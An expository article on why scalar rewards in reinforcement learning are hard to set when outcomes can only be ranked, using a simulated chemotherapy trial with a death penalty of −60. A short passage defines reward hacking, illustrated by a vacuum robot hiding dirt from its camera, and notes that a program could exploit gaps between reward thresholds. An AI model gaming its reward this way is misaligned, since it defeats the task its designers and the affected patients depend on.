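# Why scalar rewards are hard to design when outcomes are qualitative: the cancer-treatment example

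## Scalar rewards and outcomes that can only be ranked

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions, with a numerical reward after each. Yu, Liu and Nemati (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, explain that it appeals to medical researchers because treatment is also a series of decisions, about the type of drug, the dose and the timing of the next examination. A designer who applies the method to cancer must assign a number to a patient's death, because the program compares treatments by adding up the rewards that follow from them. Without a number, death would be left out of the sum, and the program would learn nothing from it. A simulated chemotherapy trial in 2009 used −60, which Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, call a "striking though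 telling" example of how arbitrary such values can become.

### A patient treated monthly

In the cancer-treatment example, a patient sees an oncologist once a month. The *state* is the information the program has at each visit, such as the size of the tumour and how well the patient feels. The *action* is the dose for the coming month. A *reward function* r(s,a) assigns one real number to each action a in each state s. This set-up is called a Markov decision process when the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action.

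A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from start to end, here one patient's course of treatment. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along it. Many systems discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t months ahead by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. If the rewards over three months are 3, 1 and −2, the return is 2 without discounting. With γ = 0.9 it is 2.28, because the bad third month counts for less.

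A *policy* is a rule for which action to take in each state, such as giving a high dose whenever the tumour exceeds a certain size and a low dose otherwise. The *Q-value* of an action in a state, Q(s,a), is the average return from taking that action now and following a given policy afterwards, usually the best one. A program with good estimates of the Q-values can then choose the dose with the highest Q-value for the patient's present state. The Q-values, and therefore the chosen dose, depend on r(s,a), which the designer wrote.

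### From many outcomes to one average

The same dosing policy may cure one patient and kill another, so each policy produces a probability distribution over trajectories, and comparing two policies means comparing their distributions. Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that standard reinforcement learning does this in two steps. It first reduces each trajectory to a number, the return, and then reduces the distribution of returns to its average. The policy with the higher average counts as better.

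Assigning each trajectory a number assumes that any two trajectories can be compared, because any two real numbers can be. Averaging these numbers also assumes that the differences between outcomes have sizes. Weighing a small chance of death against a large chance of modest relief requires the gap between death and survival to be a definite multiple of the gap between discomfort and relief.

*Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards* (Weng, 2011) identifies what adding up rewards assumes when rewards come in a finite number of grades and a course of treatment is judged only by how often each grade occurs in it. Using numerical rewards is then equivalent to imposing three conditions on how courses are ranked. Every pair of courses must be comparable. Adding one more occurrence of the same grade to both courses must not change their order. And if one course is better than another, however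 slightly, enough repetitions of that advantage must outweigh any disadvantage. Weng finds all three conditions natural and keeps them. But if death is one of the grades, the last condition implies that some number of slightly more comfortable months makes up for a death, which a clinician might well reject. Averaging over chance also requires the axioms of expected-utility theory. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) studies rankings that break such conditions, examining when a problem specified only by an ordering cannot be turned into a reinforcement-learning problem.

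### Scales, with and without distances

The distinction between ranking values and measuring the distances between them is much older than reinforcement learning. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) classified scales by how their numbers can be changed without changing what they mean. On an *ordinal scale*, only the order of the values has meaning. His classic example is the hardness of minerals, where a scientist could replace the grades 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 50 and 51 without losing any information. On an *interval scale*, the sizes of differences also have meaning. Temperature in Celsius is an example, because converting it to Fahrenheit changes the unit and the zero point but keeps equal differences equal.

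Stevens applied the same test to statistics. The median case stays the median under any renumbering that keeps the order, but the case at the average may not stay at the average, so an average requires at least an interval scale. Summing rewards into a return requires more than that, because the choice of zero can change which policy comes out best. If a designer adds 1 to every monthly reward, a patient who lives for twelve months gains 12 points, while one who dies after three months gains 3.

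Stevens conceded that psychologists routinely average ordinal data and often get fruitful results, with an error that depends on how unequal the true intervals are. Velleman and Wilkinson go further in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objecting that current uses of his scheme ignore both the classical criticisms of it and decades of progress in data analysis. Their objection concerns what an analyst may do with data, so it offers little reassurance to the designer of a reward function, who has to make up the intervals before there are any data and whose program will then act on them.

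Chess players annotate games with an ordinal scale. Fürnkranz and colleagues list the six usual marks for a move: blunder (??), bad move (?), dubious move (?!), interesting move (!?), good move (!) and excellent move (!!). Other marks grade positions, from a decisive advantage for White through equality to a decisive advantage for Black, though one of them means "unclear" and has no place in the order. Readers can tell from the marks that a dubious move is better than a blunder, but not how many dubious moves are as bad as one blunder, or what share of games White wins from a position where White "has the upper hand". They also can't convert marks for moves into marks for positions, because an excellent move may only stave off immediate defeat.

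Asking people how strongly they prefer one answer to another does not by itself determine how far apart the two rewards should be. *Beyond Binary Preferences*, a 2026 paper on learning rewards from such graded comparisons, requires the difference between two learned rewards to have the right size as well as the right sign. The procedure therefore has to convert a judgment of strong preference into a numerical difference.

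Some tasks have a natural numerical measure, such as the time people wait for a lift, an example Fürnkranz and colleagues mention. In *Improving Elevator Performance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Crites and Barto trained controllers for four lifts in a simulated ten-storey building. Seconds are equal units with a true zero, but the researchers still had four objectives to choose from: the average wait, the average of wait and ride together, the share of passengers who wait more than a minute, and the sum of the squared waits. They chose the sum of the squared waits, which keeps waits short and also encourages fair service. With this objective, one wait of 60 seconds counts as much as 36 waits of 10 seconds, whereas in a simple sum it would count as much as six.

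The choice of measure can change which lift controller looks better. With only downward traffic, a conventional controller that balanced the load among the lifts had a shorter average wait than one that divided the building into sectors (19.4 seconds against 21.4). But its average for wait and ride together was longer (53.2 seconds against 47.7), and it left more passengers waiting over a minute (2.74% against 1.12%). A designer with a natural unit such as seconds still has to decide what to count, but can measure each candidate, whereas no instrument measures how much worse death is than a bad month of side effects.

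### Outcomes with no order between them

Mineral hardness and chess moves each form a *total order*, in which every pair can be compared, whereas a *partial order* leaves some pairs incomparable. Fürnkranz and colleagues illustrate partial orders with tasks that have several goals. In cancer treatment, three patients might be judged on two criteria, the state of the tumour and the patient's wellness. At the end of treatment, the first patient is cured but has severe toxicity, meaning that the treatment has greatly reduced their wellness. The second has a stable tumour and feels well. The third is dead, which counts as the worst value on both criteria.

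One outcome *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The cured patient's outcome and the stable patient's outcome both dominate death. Neither dominates the other, because the cured patient does better on the tumour but worse on wellness.

A scalar return must give the cured patient and the stable patient either different totals, which ranks their outcomes, or the same total, which treats the outcomes as equally good. If they were equally good, slightly milder toxicity would make the cured patient's outcome better. But a doctor who finds the two outcomes incomparable may still be unable to choose between them after that small improvement.

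### Two numberings, two treatments

Even a total order over outcomes often does not determine how to rank treatments whose outcomes are uncertain. Suppose two treatments have the following results in 100 patients each, and a designer tries two reward scales that both rank cured above unchanged and unchanged above dead.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Cured | 70 | 40 |
| Unchanged | 10 | 55 |
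| Dead | 20 | 5 |
| Average reward with 1, 0 and −1 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Average reward with 1, 0 and −10 | −1.30 | −0.10 |

The program chooses treatment A when death is worth −1 and treatment B when it is worth −10. The choice switches at −2 because A produces 30 more cures and 15 more deaths than B. Whoever picks the number for death also picks how many cures offset one death, whether or not they considered that question. Joppen and Fürnkranz (2021), in *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, use the same three outcomes and conclude that no assignment of numbers avoids this trade-off. Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning*, note that numerical rewards would need an infinite penalty for death to stop cures from compensating for it. But then every treatment with any risk of death has an average reward of minus infinity, so the program can't distinguish a 1% risk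 from a 50% risk.

Reversals can occur without a catastrophe. In an example from Weng, a cautious action gives a small reward in every round, while a bold one gives a large reward followed by a 50% chance of no reward in the next round. If large, small and no reward are valued at 2, 1 and 0, and γ = 0.5, the bold policy is worth 3.2 and the cautious one 2. If the values are 10, 9 and 0, the bold policy is worth 16 and the cautious one 18.

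Weng also proves that the size of a reward does not affect the best policy when it is the only nonzero reward. If death were the only outcome with a nonzero reward, −1 and −1,000 would lead to the same best policy. The size of the penalty starts to matter when the designer also rewards another outcome, such as a smaller tumour.

### Rules that use only the order

A designer could drop the numbers and keep the ranking. Fürnkranz and colleagues replace the average with *stochastic dominance*, using a version for partial orders from earlier work by Massey. In its simple form, one policy is at least as good as another if, for every outcome, it is at least as likely to reach that outcome or something better. Such a policy also has at least as high an average under every numbering that respects the order, so the comparison doesn't depend on which numbers the designer chooses. However, many pairs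 of policies stay unranked. For example, treatment A cures more patients but treatment B keeps more of them alive, so neither dominates.

Gilbert and Weng (2016), in *Quantile Reinforcement Learning*, judge a policy by the outcome at a chosen point in the ranking, such as the median. This method can compare any two policies, and it still only requires that outcomes be ranked. The median favours treatment A, because the median patient is cured under A and unchanged under B. The tenth percentile favours B, because the patient at that point is dead under A and unchanged under B. The designer no longer sets a penalty for death but still has to choose the percentile, and that choice determines whether A's cures outweigh its deaths.

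Joppen and Fürnkranz's basic algorithm chooses the treatment whose outcome more often beats the other's, with ties counting half. Treatment A wins about 60% of these pairings with B, no matter how bad death is considered to be. They acknowledge that, by this rule, a treatment that succeeds in more than half of all cases is better than no treatment, even if it kills 49% of patients.

Their remedy is an algorithm that compares treatments in stages. A designer can begin with a stage that considers only whether patients live or die. The algorithm discards any treatment that a statistical test finds significantly worse at that stage, and compares cures only among the treatments that remain. No number of cures can then offset a detectable excess of deaths. This position is also severe, since with enough patients treatment B would beat treatment A even if B cured nobody. The designer also has to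 set the test's threshold, which determines how strong the evidence of extra deaths must be before the algorithm discards a treatment.

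## A simulated chemotherapy trial with hand-set rewards

The −60 comes from *Reinforcement learning design for cancer clinical trials* (Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng, 2009), in which three biostatisticians kept numerical rewards and chose the numbers themselves. They wanted a trial that could discover new treatment plans and fit them to individual patients, whereas a conventional trial compares a few treatments chosen in advance. One widely used chemotherapy plan gives the maximum dose for some time and then lets the patient recover without the drug. This plan is easy to carry out but may not be the best way to control the tumour.

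In the "clinical reinforcement trial" proposed by Zhao and colleagues, doctors give each patient a randomly chosen treatment at every stage and record what happens. Q-learning then estimates which treatment works best for which patient at which time. Researchers must specify beforehand when the decisions take place, which treatments are possible at each one, and a utility function that contains an "appropriately weighted combination" of outcomes. The design includes no procedure for finding the appropriate weights.

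They tested the method on simulated patients, and such tests are still common. The review *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care* describes later programs that adjust chemotherapy doses, also in simulated patients. It describes reinforcement learning as less mature in cancer medicine than other kinds of machine learning.

### How the simulated patients respond

Two numbers describe a patient at the start of each month: the tumour size Y and the toxicity X, with higher values meaning worse health. Both start at random values between 0 and 2. The dose D runs from 0 to 1, the maximum acceptable dose, and treatment lasts six months. If Y₀ and X₀ are the patient's starting values, one month of treatment changes the two numbers as follows:

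new X = X + 0.1 × max(Y, Y₀) + 1.2 × (D − 0.5)

new Y = Y + 0.15 × max(X, X₀) − 1.2 × (D − 0.5)

The last term in each equation is the drug's effect. A dose above 0.5 shrinks the tumour and raises toxicity by the same amount, and a dose below 0.5 does the reverse. The middle terms link the two problems, so a larger tumour makes the patient feel worse and a sicker patient's tumour grows faster. The second equation applies only while there is a tumour, so once Y reaches 0 it stays there and the patient counts as cured.

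Zhao and colleagues meant these equations to represent a plausible generic cancer. They point out that the model leaves out the difference between reversible and irreversible toxicity, which they call potentially enormous. In the simulation, a patient can recover from any level of toxicity if the tumour has gone and the dose is low enough, even though some toxicity in real patients, such as permanent nerve damage, is irreversible.

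Patients can also die. The *hazard*, which is the rate of death during a month, equals exp(c + Y + X), where c is a constant and Y and X take their values at the end of that month. The probability of dying that month is 1 − exp(−hazard). The 2009 paper doesn't give a value for c. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, a later paper by Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues that reuses the model, sets c to −4 and attributes that choice to the original trial. Tumour size and toxicity have equal weight, so one extra unit of either multiplies the hazard by about 2.7.

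The paper doesn't discuss this, but the drug terms cancel when the two equations are added. As long as some tumour remains, the dose therefore has no effect on Y + X at the end of the same month, and the total rises by at least 0.1 × Y₀ + 0.15 × X₀. The hazard can fall only after the tumour has disappeared, when a low dose reduces toxicity and there is no tumour left to grow. A good policy should therefore either clear the tumour quickly and then almost stop the drug or, if the tumour is too large for that, keep tumour size and toxicity from rising far above their starting values.

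### Eight scores and four thresholds

The reward function scores each month. If the patient dies, the score is −60. Otherwise, it is the sum of a toxicity score and a tumour score.

| What happens during the month | Score |
|---|---|
| The patient dies | −60 |
| Toxicity falls by 0.5 or more | +5 |
| Toxicity rises by 0.5 or more | −5 |
| Toxicity changes by less than 0.5 | 0 |
| Tumour size is zero at the end of the month | +15 |
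| The tumour shrinks by 0.5 or more but remains | +5 |
| The tumour grows by 0.5 or more | −5 |
| The tumour changes by less than 0.5 and remains | 0 |

The four thresholds are a rise and a fall of 0.5 in each of the two measures. Zhao and colleagues say they set a high penalty for death, −60, because overall survival is the main outcome of interest in most large trials. They describe the 15 as a relatively high bonus for a cure. These reasons support ranking death last and cure first, but they don't explain why the penalty for death should be 60 points rather than 30 or 600. They also give no reason for scoring a half-unit change in tumour size the same as a half-unit change in toxicity.

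The cure bonus can be read in two ways. The formula gives 15 points for every month that ends with no tumour, so a patient cured in the third month earns the bonus four times, for a total of 60 points, which equals the penalty for a death. The text describes a bonus "when a patient is cured", which could also mean a single bonus of 15 points. The two readings give an early cure very different weights relative to a death.

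### One month at three doses

The following calculation applies the trial's equations and scores to a patient in the first month of treatment with a tumour size of 1.5 and a toxicity of 0.5. Cheng and colleagues use these starting values to illustrate the model, but the calculation does not appear in any of the papers.

Before the drug has any effect, toxicity rises by 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 and the tumour grows by 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. A dose of 0.7 adds 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.24 to toxicity and subtracts 0.24 from the tumour's size. In total, toxicity rises by 0.39 and the tumour shrinks by 0.165. The changes for the other doses are calculated in the same way.

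| | Dose 0.1 | Dose 0.7 | Dose 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in toxicity | −0.330 | +0.390 | +0.750 |
| Change in tumour size | +0.555 | −0.165 | −0.525 |
| Toxicity at the end of the month | 0.170 | 0.890 | 1.250 |
| Tumour size at the end of the month | 2.055 | 1.335 | 0.975 |
| Tumour size plus toxicity | 2.225 | 2.225 | 2.225 |
| Score for toxicity | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Score for the tumour | −5 | 0 | +5 |
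| Reward if the patient survives | −5 | 0 | 0 |

All three doses carry the same risk of death. With c = −4, the hazard is exp(−1.775), or about 0.169, which gives a 15.6% chance of dying that month. A different c would change this percentage equally for all three doses. Yet the lowest dose's reward is 5 points lower than the other two, because the tumour's growth of 0.555 crosses a threshold and the fall of 0.33 in toxicity does not.

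Doses of 0.7 and 1.0 both receive a reward of 0, although their effects over the month are quite different. At 0.7, the changes in toxicity and tumour size are too small to affect the reward, while at 1.0 they are large enough to count but cancel out. A dose of 0.9 receives −5, because toxicity rises by 0.63, which subtracts 5 points, while the tumour shrinks by only 0.405, which adds nothing. The reward therefore falls and then recovers as the dose increases, even though the patient's condition changes gradually. A program could exploit such gaps between thresholds.

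A program that maximises the return also takes account of later months, which the three doses affect differently. A dose of 1.0 leaves the tumour less than half the size that a dose of 0.1 would, so a cure is closer, but the high toxicity will make the remaining tumour grow faster. Whatever the second dose is, the sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end of the second month will be 2.51 after a first dose of 0.1 or 0.7 and 2.56 after a first dose of 1.0. Whether the smaller tumour is worth the extra toxicity depends on how likely a cure is in the remaining months and how many points a cure earns.

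### Learning doses from random treatment

To produce training data, Zhao and colleagues simulated 1,000 patients and gave them random doses. The first dose was between 0.5 and 1, so that every patient started with a substantial amount of the drug, and later doses were between 0 and 1. Because the doses were random, patients in similar condition received different treatments, and the program could compare the results. It had no access to the equations that generated those results.

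Q-learning then worked backwards from the last month. The Q-value of a dose in the sixth month is the average reward for that month, because nothing follows it. The program estimated this value from the patient's toxicity, tumour size and dose. For the fifth month, it added each patient's reward to the highest Q-value for the patient's state in the sixth. It continued in this way to the first month, without discounting later rewards.

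Toxicity, tumour size and dose are continuous, so the program couldn't list a Q-value for every combination and had to estimate values between the cases in the data. It mainly used *support vector regression*, which fits a smooth function to the data and ignores errors smaller than a set margin. The researchers also tried *extremely randomized trees*, which average the predictions of 50 decision trees with partly random branching. The choice of method can affect how accurate the estimates are, but not whether the scores in the data are the right ones.

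### Results against constant doses

Zhao and colleagues tested the learned policy against ten constant doses, from 0.1 to 1.0, using 200 new simulated patients for each. The table gives the averages after six months for both versions of the learned policy and five of the constant doses.

| Treatment | Toxicity | Tumour size | Sum of the two | Survival probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, support vector regression | 1.276 | 1.993 | 3.269 | 0.442 |
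| Learned, randomized trees | 1.328 | 1.866 | 3.194 | 0.441 |
| Constant dose 0.1 | −0.411 | 4.737 | 4.326 | 0.240 |
| Constant dose 0.4 | 1.217 | 2.654 | 3.870 | 0.377 |
| Constant dose 0.5 | 1.783 | 2.133 | 3.916 | 0.363 |
| Constant dose 0.7 | 3.016 | 1.203 | 4.219 | 0.275 |
| Constant dose 1.0 | 5.141 | 0.257 | 5.397 | 0.003 |

The learned policy had the lowest sum of toxicity and tumour size and the highest survival. It kept 44% of patients alive, compared with about 38% for the best constant dose, 0.4. The learned policy did not have the lowest sum in the first three months, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that the method can trade worse early results for later benefits.

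The researchers call the learned policy "absolutely superior" to every constant dose when toxicity and tumour size are combined in one criterion. That claim depends on adding the two measures with equal weight. As the researchers expected, some constant doses did better on each measure separately. Of the ten constant doses, the learned policy Pareto-dominates only the 0.5 dose on these averages.

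A recalculation from the published averages shows how far the weights could move before the ranking changed. The policy learned with support vector regression would lose to a constant dose of 0.1 if a unit of toxicity counted for more than about 1.6 units of tumour, and to a constant dose of 0.8 if a unit of tumour counted for more than about 2.1 units of toxicity. A doctor who considered tumour size three times as important as toxicity would therefore prefer a constant dose to the learned policy. However, that doctor would also have chosen different rewards, and the program would then have learned a different policy.

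The survival figures are stronger evidence because readers can compare them without adding tumour size to toxicity. But the simulated hazard adds the two with equal weight, so the same assumption affects survival. The averages for the highest dose are also hard to interpret as outcomes for living patients, because they cover all 200 patients in the group, and a survival probability of 0.003 implies that fewer than one of them would still be alive.

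Under the learned policy, one simulated patient who started with a toxicity of 0.30 and a tumour size of 1.05 received doses of 1.00, 0.74 and 1.00. The tumour disappeared in the third month, and the doses then dropped to 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01. Zhao and colleagues explain that the doses dropped because a high dose would cause unnecessary toxicity.

Even with no drug, this patient's toxicity would fall by only 0.495 a month after the cure, just short of the reward table's threshold for earning 5 points. Any dose from 0 to about 0.8 would therefore score zero for toxicity. A dose near zero had a higher expected reward only because lower toxicity reduces the risk of death, which brings a penalty and stops the patient from earning more points. With c = −4, a dose of 0.8 in the fourth month would have given the patient a 21% chance of dying that month, compared with 9% for the 0.04 the program chose.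 So the toxicity scores, which seem to be there to protect the patient from overtreatment, did nothing to bring the dose below about 0.8.

### What the researchers said about the scores

Zhao and colleagues called their reward function simplistic, wrote that it was "unclear how changing these numbers affects" the resulting treatment plans, and left the question for further research. Cheng and colleagues write that Zhao's team noticed the thresholds and scores strongly influence the results. A strong influence is plausible, given how much of the dosing depends on the penalty for death, but Zhao's 2009 paper reports no run with a different set of scores that would show it.

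The researchers suggested basing future rewards on the outcomes that clinical trials already use, such as overall survival, survival without disease progression, or survival adjusted for quality of life. They also proposed using records of past trials to model which measurements predict long-term survival, and building the reward function from that model. This could replace some guesses with data. If past patients with a half-unit larger tumour lived two months less on average, and those with a half-unit more toxicity lived one month less, a designer would have grounds for weighting the tumour twice as heavily. However, the data would justify those weights only for predicting survival, and would not measure how much a patient minds feeling ill.

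### Survival time as the reward

The same group took up the first of these suggestions in a second simulated trial, reported in *Reinforcement Learning Strategies for Clinical Trials in Non-small Cell Lung Cancer* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2011). The simulated patients have advanced lung cancer, which is typically treated in several *lines*, each a course of one drug or combination. Patients usually move to the next line when the disease progresses. The program chooses a drug for each of the first two lines and decides when to begin the second. Its reward is the patient's survival time.

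This reward needs no invented scores. Months are a natural unit, like the seconds in the lift example, and the months lived during each line of treatment add up to the patient's total survival. Death needs no penalty because it ends the count.

In an early version of the simulation, first-line treatment lasted 2.8 months, and second-line treatment could start immediately or up to four months later. Each line had two possible drugs, and the patients fell into four groups that differed in quality of life and tumour size. The program learned from 100 patients in each group, and the researchers tested its choices on 100 new ones. Average survival was 16.45 months, close to the 16.55 months possible if every group got its best treatment. The best single plan for all patients gave 14.71 months. The program did better than that plan because it matched treatment to the group. For instance, patients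 with a large tumour and a good quality of life did best when second-line treatment began immediately.

Some patients leave a trial before they die, which is a problem for survival time but not for monthly scores. If a patient drops out after ten months, the researchers know only that the patient survived at least ten months. They modified support vector regression so that it penalises a prediction below ten months for this patient but not one above it. In the simulation, this worked better than discarding the patients who dropped out, particularly when there were many of them. Longer follow-up could in principle supply the missing survival times, but it could not determine the correct score for a death.

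However, the reward counts a month in bed with severe side effects the same as a month of normal life. The program uses quality of life only to predict survival. If one treatment gave an average of 14 months with constant nausea and another gave 13.5 months without it, the program would choose the first. Averaging months also commits the designer to a view about risk. It values an even chance of dying at once or living 24 months the same as a certain 12 months, but many patients would not.

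This omission matters for one group of simulated patients, who had a good quality of life and a small tumour. The start date of their second-line treatment made almost no difference to how long they lived. Such a patient might well prefer a few more months without chemotherapy, but the program's reward does not account for that preference.

Real second-line drugs pose the same problem. In their 2009 paper, Zhao and colleagues write that the three drugs then approved for second-line treatment appeared similarly effective, including in overall survival, but had significantly different side effects. A reward based only on survival would be nearly the same for all three, even though their side effects could be a patient's main reason for choosing between them. Quality-adjusted survival would distinguish them by counting a month of severe side effects as, say, half a month, but someone would have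 to decide whether the right fraction is a half or three quarters.

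## The penalty of −60 for a patient's death

Two years after the simulated trial, Cheng and colleagues criticized one of its eight scores, the −60 for a patient's death, as "a rather arbitrary number". They argued that in medicine a numerical reward function is extremely hard to specify and will always be open to debate. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the passage almost word for word in 2012. Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning: evolutionary direct policy search*, asked how anyone could assign a reasonable number to a patient's death. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, used the trial to illustrate a general difficulty with rewards. In another survey, Yu and colleagues cited both the −60 and the +15 for a cure, and noted that most medical applications still rely on simple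 numerical rewards that someone has to define beforehand.

Fürnkranz or Hüllermeier co-wrote all of these papers except the survey by Yu and colleagues. Both were working on methods that learn from comparisons instead of numerical rewards, so the −60 was a convenient example for them. Its frequent appearance is therefore only weak evidence that it was a bad choice.

The objection can also mean either that a correct penalty exists but nobody knows it, or that no number could be correct. If the penalty is unknown, a designer can look for evidence, for instance by asking patients, but if no correct penalty exists, the designer needs a different kind of goal. Cheng and colleagues seem to mean that the right numbers are unknown when they call them hard to specify. But their remedy, a partial order that leaves some treatments incomparable, fits better with the view that no right numbers exist.

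### Four problems with designing rewards

Wirth and colleagues list four problems that make rewards hard to design. One is *reward hacking*, in which a program earns a high reward without doing the intended task, like a robot vacuum cleaner that covers up dirt so that its camera no longer detects it. Another is *reward shaping*, in which the designer adds rewards that guide the program towards the goal, but this guidance is hard to balance against the goal itself.

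The other two problems apply directly to the −60 penalty. Some applications seem to need infinite rewards because certain events "should be avoided at any cost". The survey's example is a patient's death in the trial by Zhao and colleagues. An infinite penalty breaks the usual algorithms, so designers have to pick an arbitrary finite one. The last problem arises when designers combine several objectives into one number without knowing the right trade-off between them. They then have to try different weights and see which resulting policy comes closest to what they wanted.

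These two descriptions of the penalty are hard to reconcile. If doctors should avoid death no matter what, every finite penalty is too small, but if the penalty is one side of a trade-off, there may be a right finite value that the designer has to find. Zhao and colleagues justified −60 as a high penalty for the outcome that matters most in large trials, so they were setting a trade-off.

Trying different weights helps only if someone can recognise a good policy. Suppose a doctor compares a dosing policy learned with a penalty of −60 to one learned with −600 and prefers the second. The doctor has then weighed cures against deaths by comparing the results of whole policies, without having to name a number.

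### What the scores imply about risk

The number −60 has meaning only through its ratios to the other scores, because multiplying all eight scores by ten would leave every choice the same. A simple calculation, which is not in any of these papers, shows what the ratios imply.

Suppose a program must choose once between leaving a patient's condition unchanged, which scores 0, and a treatment that either cures the patient, for +15, or kills the patient, for −60. If the risk of death is p, the treatment's average score is 15(1 − p) − 60p, which is above zero when p is below 15/75, or 20%. More generally, if the benefit scores g and death scores −L, the highest acceptable risk is g/(g + L).

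| Benefit | Score for death | Highest acceptable risk of death | Benefits that offset one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cure, +15 | −60 | 20% | 4 |
| Cure, +15 | −600 | 2.4% | 40 |
| A month's tumour shrinkage, +5 | −60 | 7.7% | 12 |
| A month's tumour shrinkage, +5 | −600 | 0.8% | 120 |

The last column also applies to treatments that leave some patients unchanged. With the trial's scores, the program prefers the riskier of two treatments if it produces more than four extra cures for each extra death. In the earlier hypothetical example, treatment A cures 70 of 100 patients and treatment B cures 40, but the program would choose B because A produces only two extra cures for each extra death.

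Whether a 20% risk of death is too high depends on the patient. Someone whose tumour will soon be fatal might accept it for a cure, while someone with a slow-growing tumour might not. A 7.7% risk in return for one month's shrinkage is harder to defend, since the tumour may grow back the month after.

The calculation assumes that the patient faces no risk of dying without the treatment. In the worked example of the first month, the patient had a 15.6% chance of dying at any of the three doses. If a patient would face that risk without the treatment, the program would accept a treatment that either cures or kills as long as the chance of death was no more than about 32%.

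The calculation also counts the cure bonus only once, but the bonus is ambiguous, and the trial's formula implies that a cured patient earns 15 points every month. On that reading, a cure in the first month brings 90 points by the end of the sixth. The highest acceptable risk then rises from 20% to 60%, and the designer would have to raise the penalty for death from 60 to 360 to bring it back to 20%.

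Over several months, how much a death lowers the return depends on the scores the patient would otherwise have received. Suppose two patients might die in the fourth month. One is cured and would otherwise earn 15 points in each of the last three months, so death lowers the return by 60 + 45 = 105 points. The other has a growing tumour and would score −5 in each of those months, so death lowers the return by only 60 − 15 = 45 points. The program therefore gains more than twice as much by keeping the cured patient alive. This difference comes from the tumour scores, so a designer who looked only at the −60 would miss it.

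In Zhao's simulation, choosing a dose never means trading a chance of cure against a risk of death in the same month, because a dose just large enough to clear the tumour carries the same risk of death that month as a weaker one. The penalty affects the choice of dose through later months, when toxicity left over from treatment raises the risk. The 20% figure is the risk of death that the scores would permit for a cure, not a risk that the learned policy actually took.

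The penalty's size can matter less when fewer outcomes are possible, as in a different simulation. *Precision medicine as a control problem* (2018) describes a program that treats simulated sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and scores death at −250 and recovery at +250. Each simulated course ends only when the patient recovers or dies. If a patient could also end unchanged, with a score of 0, the formula above implies that the program would accept a 50% risk of death to cure them.

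If a patient can only recover or die, any pair of numbers that ranks recovery above death favours the treatment with the best chance of recovery. The size of the gap matters only relative to the other terms in the reward, such as a penalty of one point per unit of drug. Since recovery and death are 500 points apart, an extra unit of drug is worth giving if it lowers the risk of death by more than 0.2 percentage points, leaving the other terms aside. In Zhao's trial, patients can end the six months in many conditions between cured and dead, and the −60 affects how the program weighs all of them.

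### Why an infinite penalty fails

An infinite penalty gives every treatment with any risk of death an expected reward of minus infinity. In Zhao's trial the hazard never reaches zero, so every policy would have the same expected reward, and the program would have no basis for choosing one dose over another.

The learning algorithm would fail even earlier. The usual form of Q-learning updates an estimate by adding a fraction of the difference between a new estimate and the old one. After some deaths have been recorded, both estimates can be minus infinity, and their difference is undefined. Zhao's version fits a smooth function to the patients' scores, and no such function can take the value minus infinity.

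A very large finite penalty avoids these failures, but it makes learning harder. Suppose 200 patients receive a dose that kills 15.6% of patients on average. The share who die will typically differ from 15.6% by about 2.6 percentage points through chance. This error shifts the average score by about 1.5 points if the penalty for death is −60, and by about 15 points, as much as a cure is worth, if the penalty is −600. The program would then need data from far more patients to learn which of two equally dangerous treatments cures more people.

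A large penalty can also make a program too cautious. Joppen and Fürnkranz describe platform games in which a character has to jump over deadly gaps to make progress. A program that averages scores often leaves the character standing still, which other researchers have called cowardly, because a few fatal jumps pull the average score for jumping below the steady score for staying put. Death weighs too heavily in the average in these games, but −60 gives it too little weight if the penalty should be infinite, as Wirth and colleagues demand.

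Zap and colleagues suggest making death the lowest grade on an ordinal scale and using policies that avoid that grade completely. This works when a safe action exists, as it does for a character who can stand still. Zhao's patients have no safe action, since they can die at any dose, including zero.

### Putting survival first

Expected-utility theory explains what a finite penalty assumes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, worked out when a person's choices under risk match the averages of a single number. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, restate the theory in terms of *lotteries*, which are options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. A treatment with known chances of cure and death is a lottery. The theory has four axioms:

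- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or considers them equally good.
- Transitivity: if the first lottery is at least as good as the second, and the second at least as good as the third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same chance of the same third lottery does not change which of them the person prefers.
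- Continuity: if a lottery lies between a better one and a worse one, some mixture of the better and the worse is exactly as good as the one in between.

A person whose choices satisfy all four axioms chooses as if averaging a fixed set of scores for the outcomes. Anyone who chooses by such averages also satisfies the axioms. The scores are unique except for their unit and zero point, so they form an interval scale in Stevens's sense.

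The continuity axiom makes the penalty for death finite. If a doctor ranks cure above no change and no change above death, the axiom implies that treating and not treating are equally good at some risk of death. A doctor who could name this break-even risk would determine the penalty. If a cure scores 15 and no change scores 0, a break-even risk of 20% means that death must score −60, while a risk of 2% means that it must score −735.

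A doctor who always puts survival first has no such break-even risk. This doctor follows a *lexicographic* rule, which compares options on the most important criterion and uses the next only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match. Shakerinava and colleagues express this idea in their Safety First axiom, under which any chance of the catastrophic outcome, however small, makes a lottery worse than every lottery without that outcome.

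This rule violates Continuity. If a treatment either cures or kills the patient, the doctor considers it worse than no change even when the risk of death is one in a billion. The doctor considers it better than no change only when the risk is exactly zero, because the cure is then certain. No level of risk makes the two options equally good to the doctor, so no finite penalty can reproduce the doctor's preferences.

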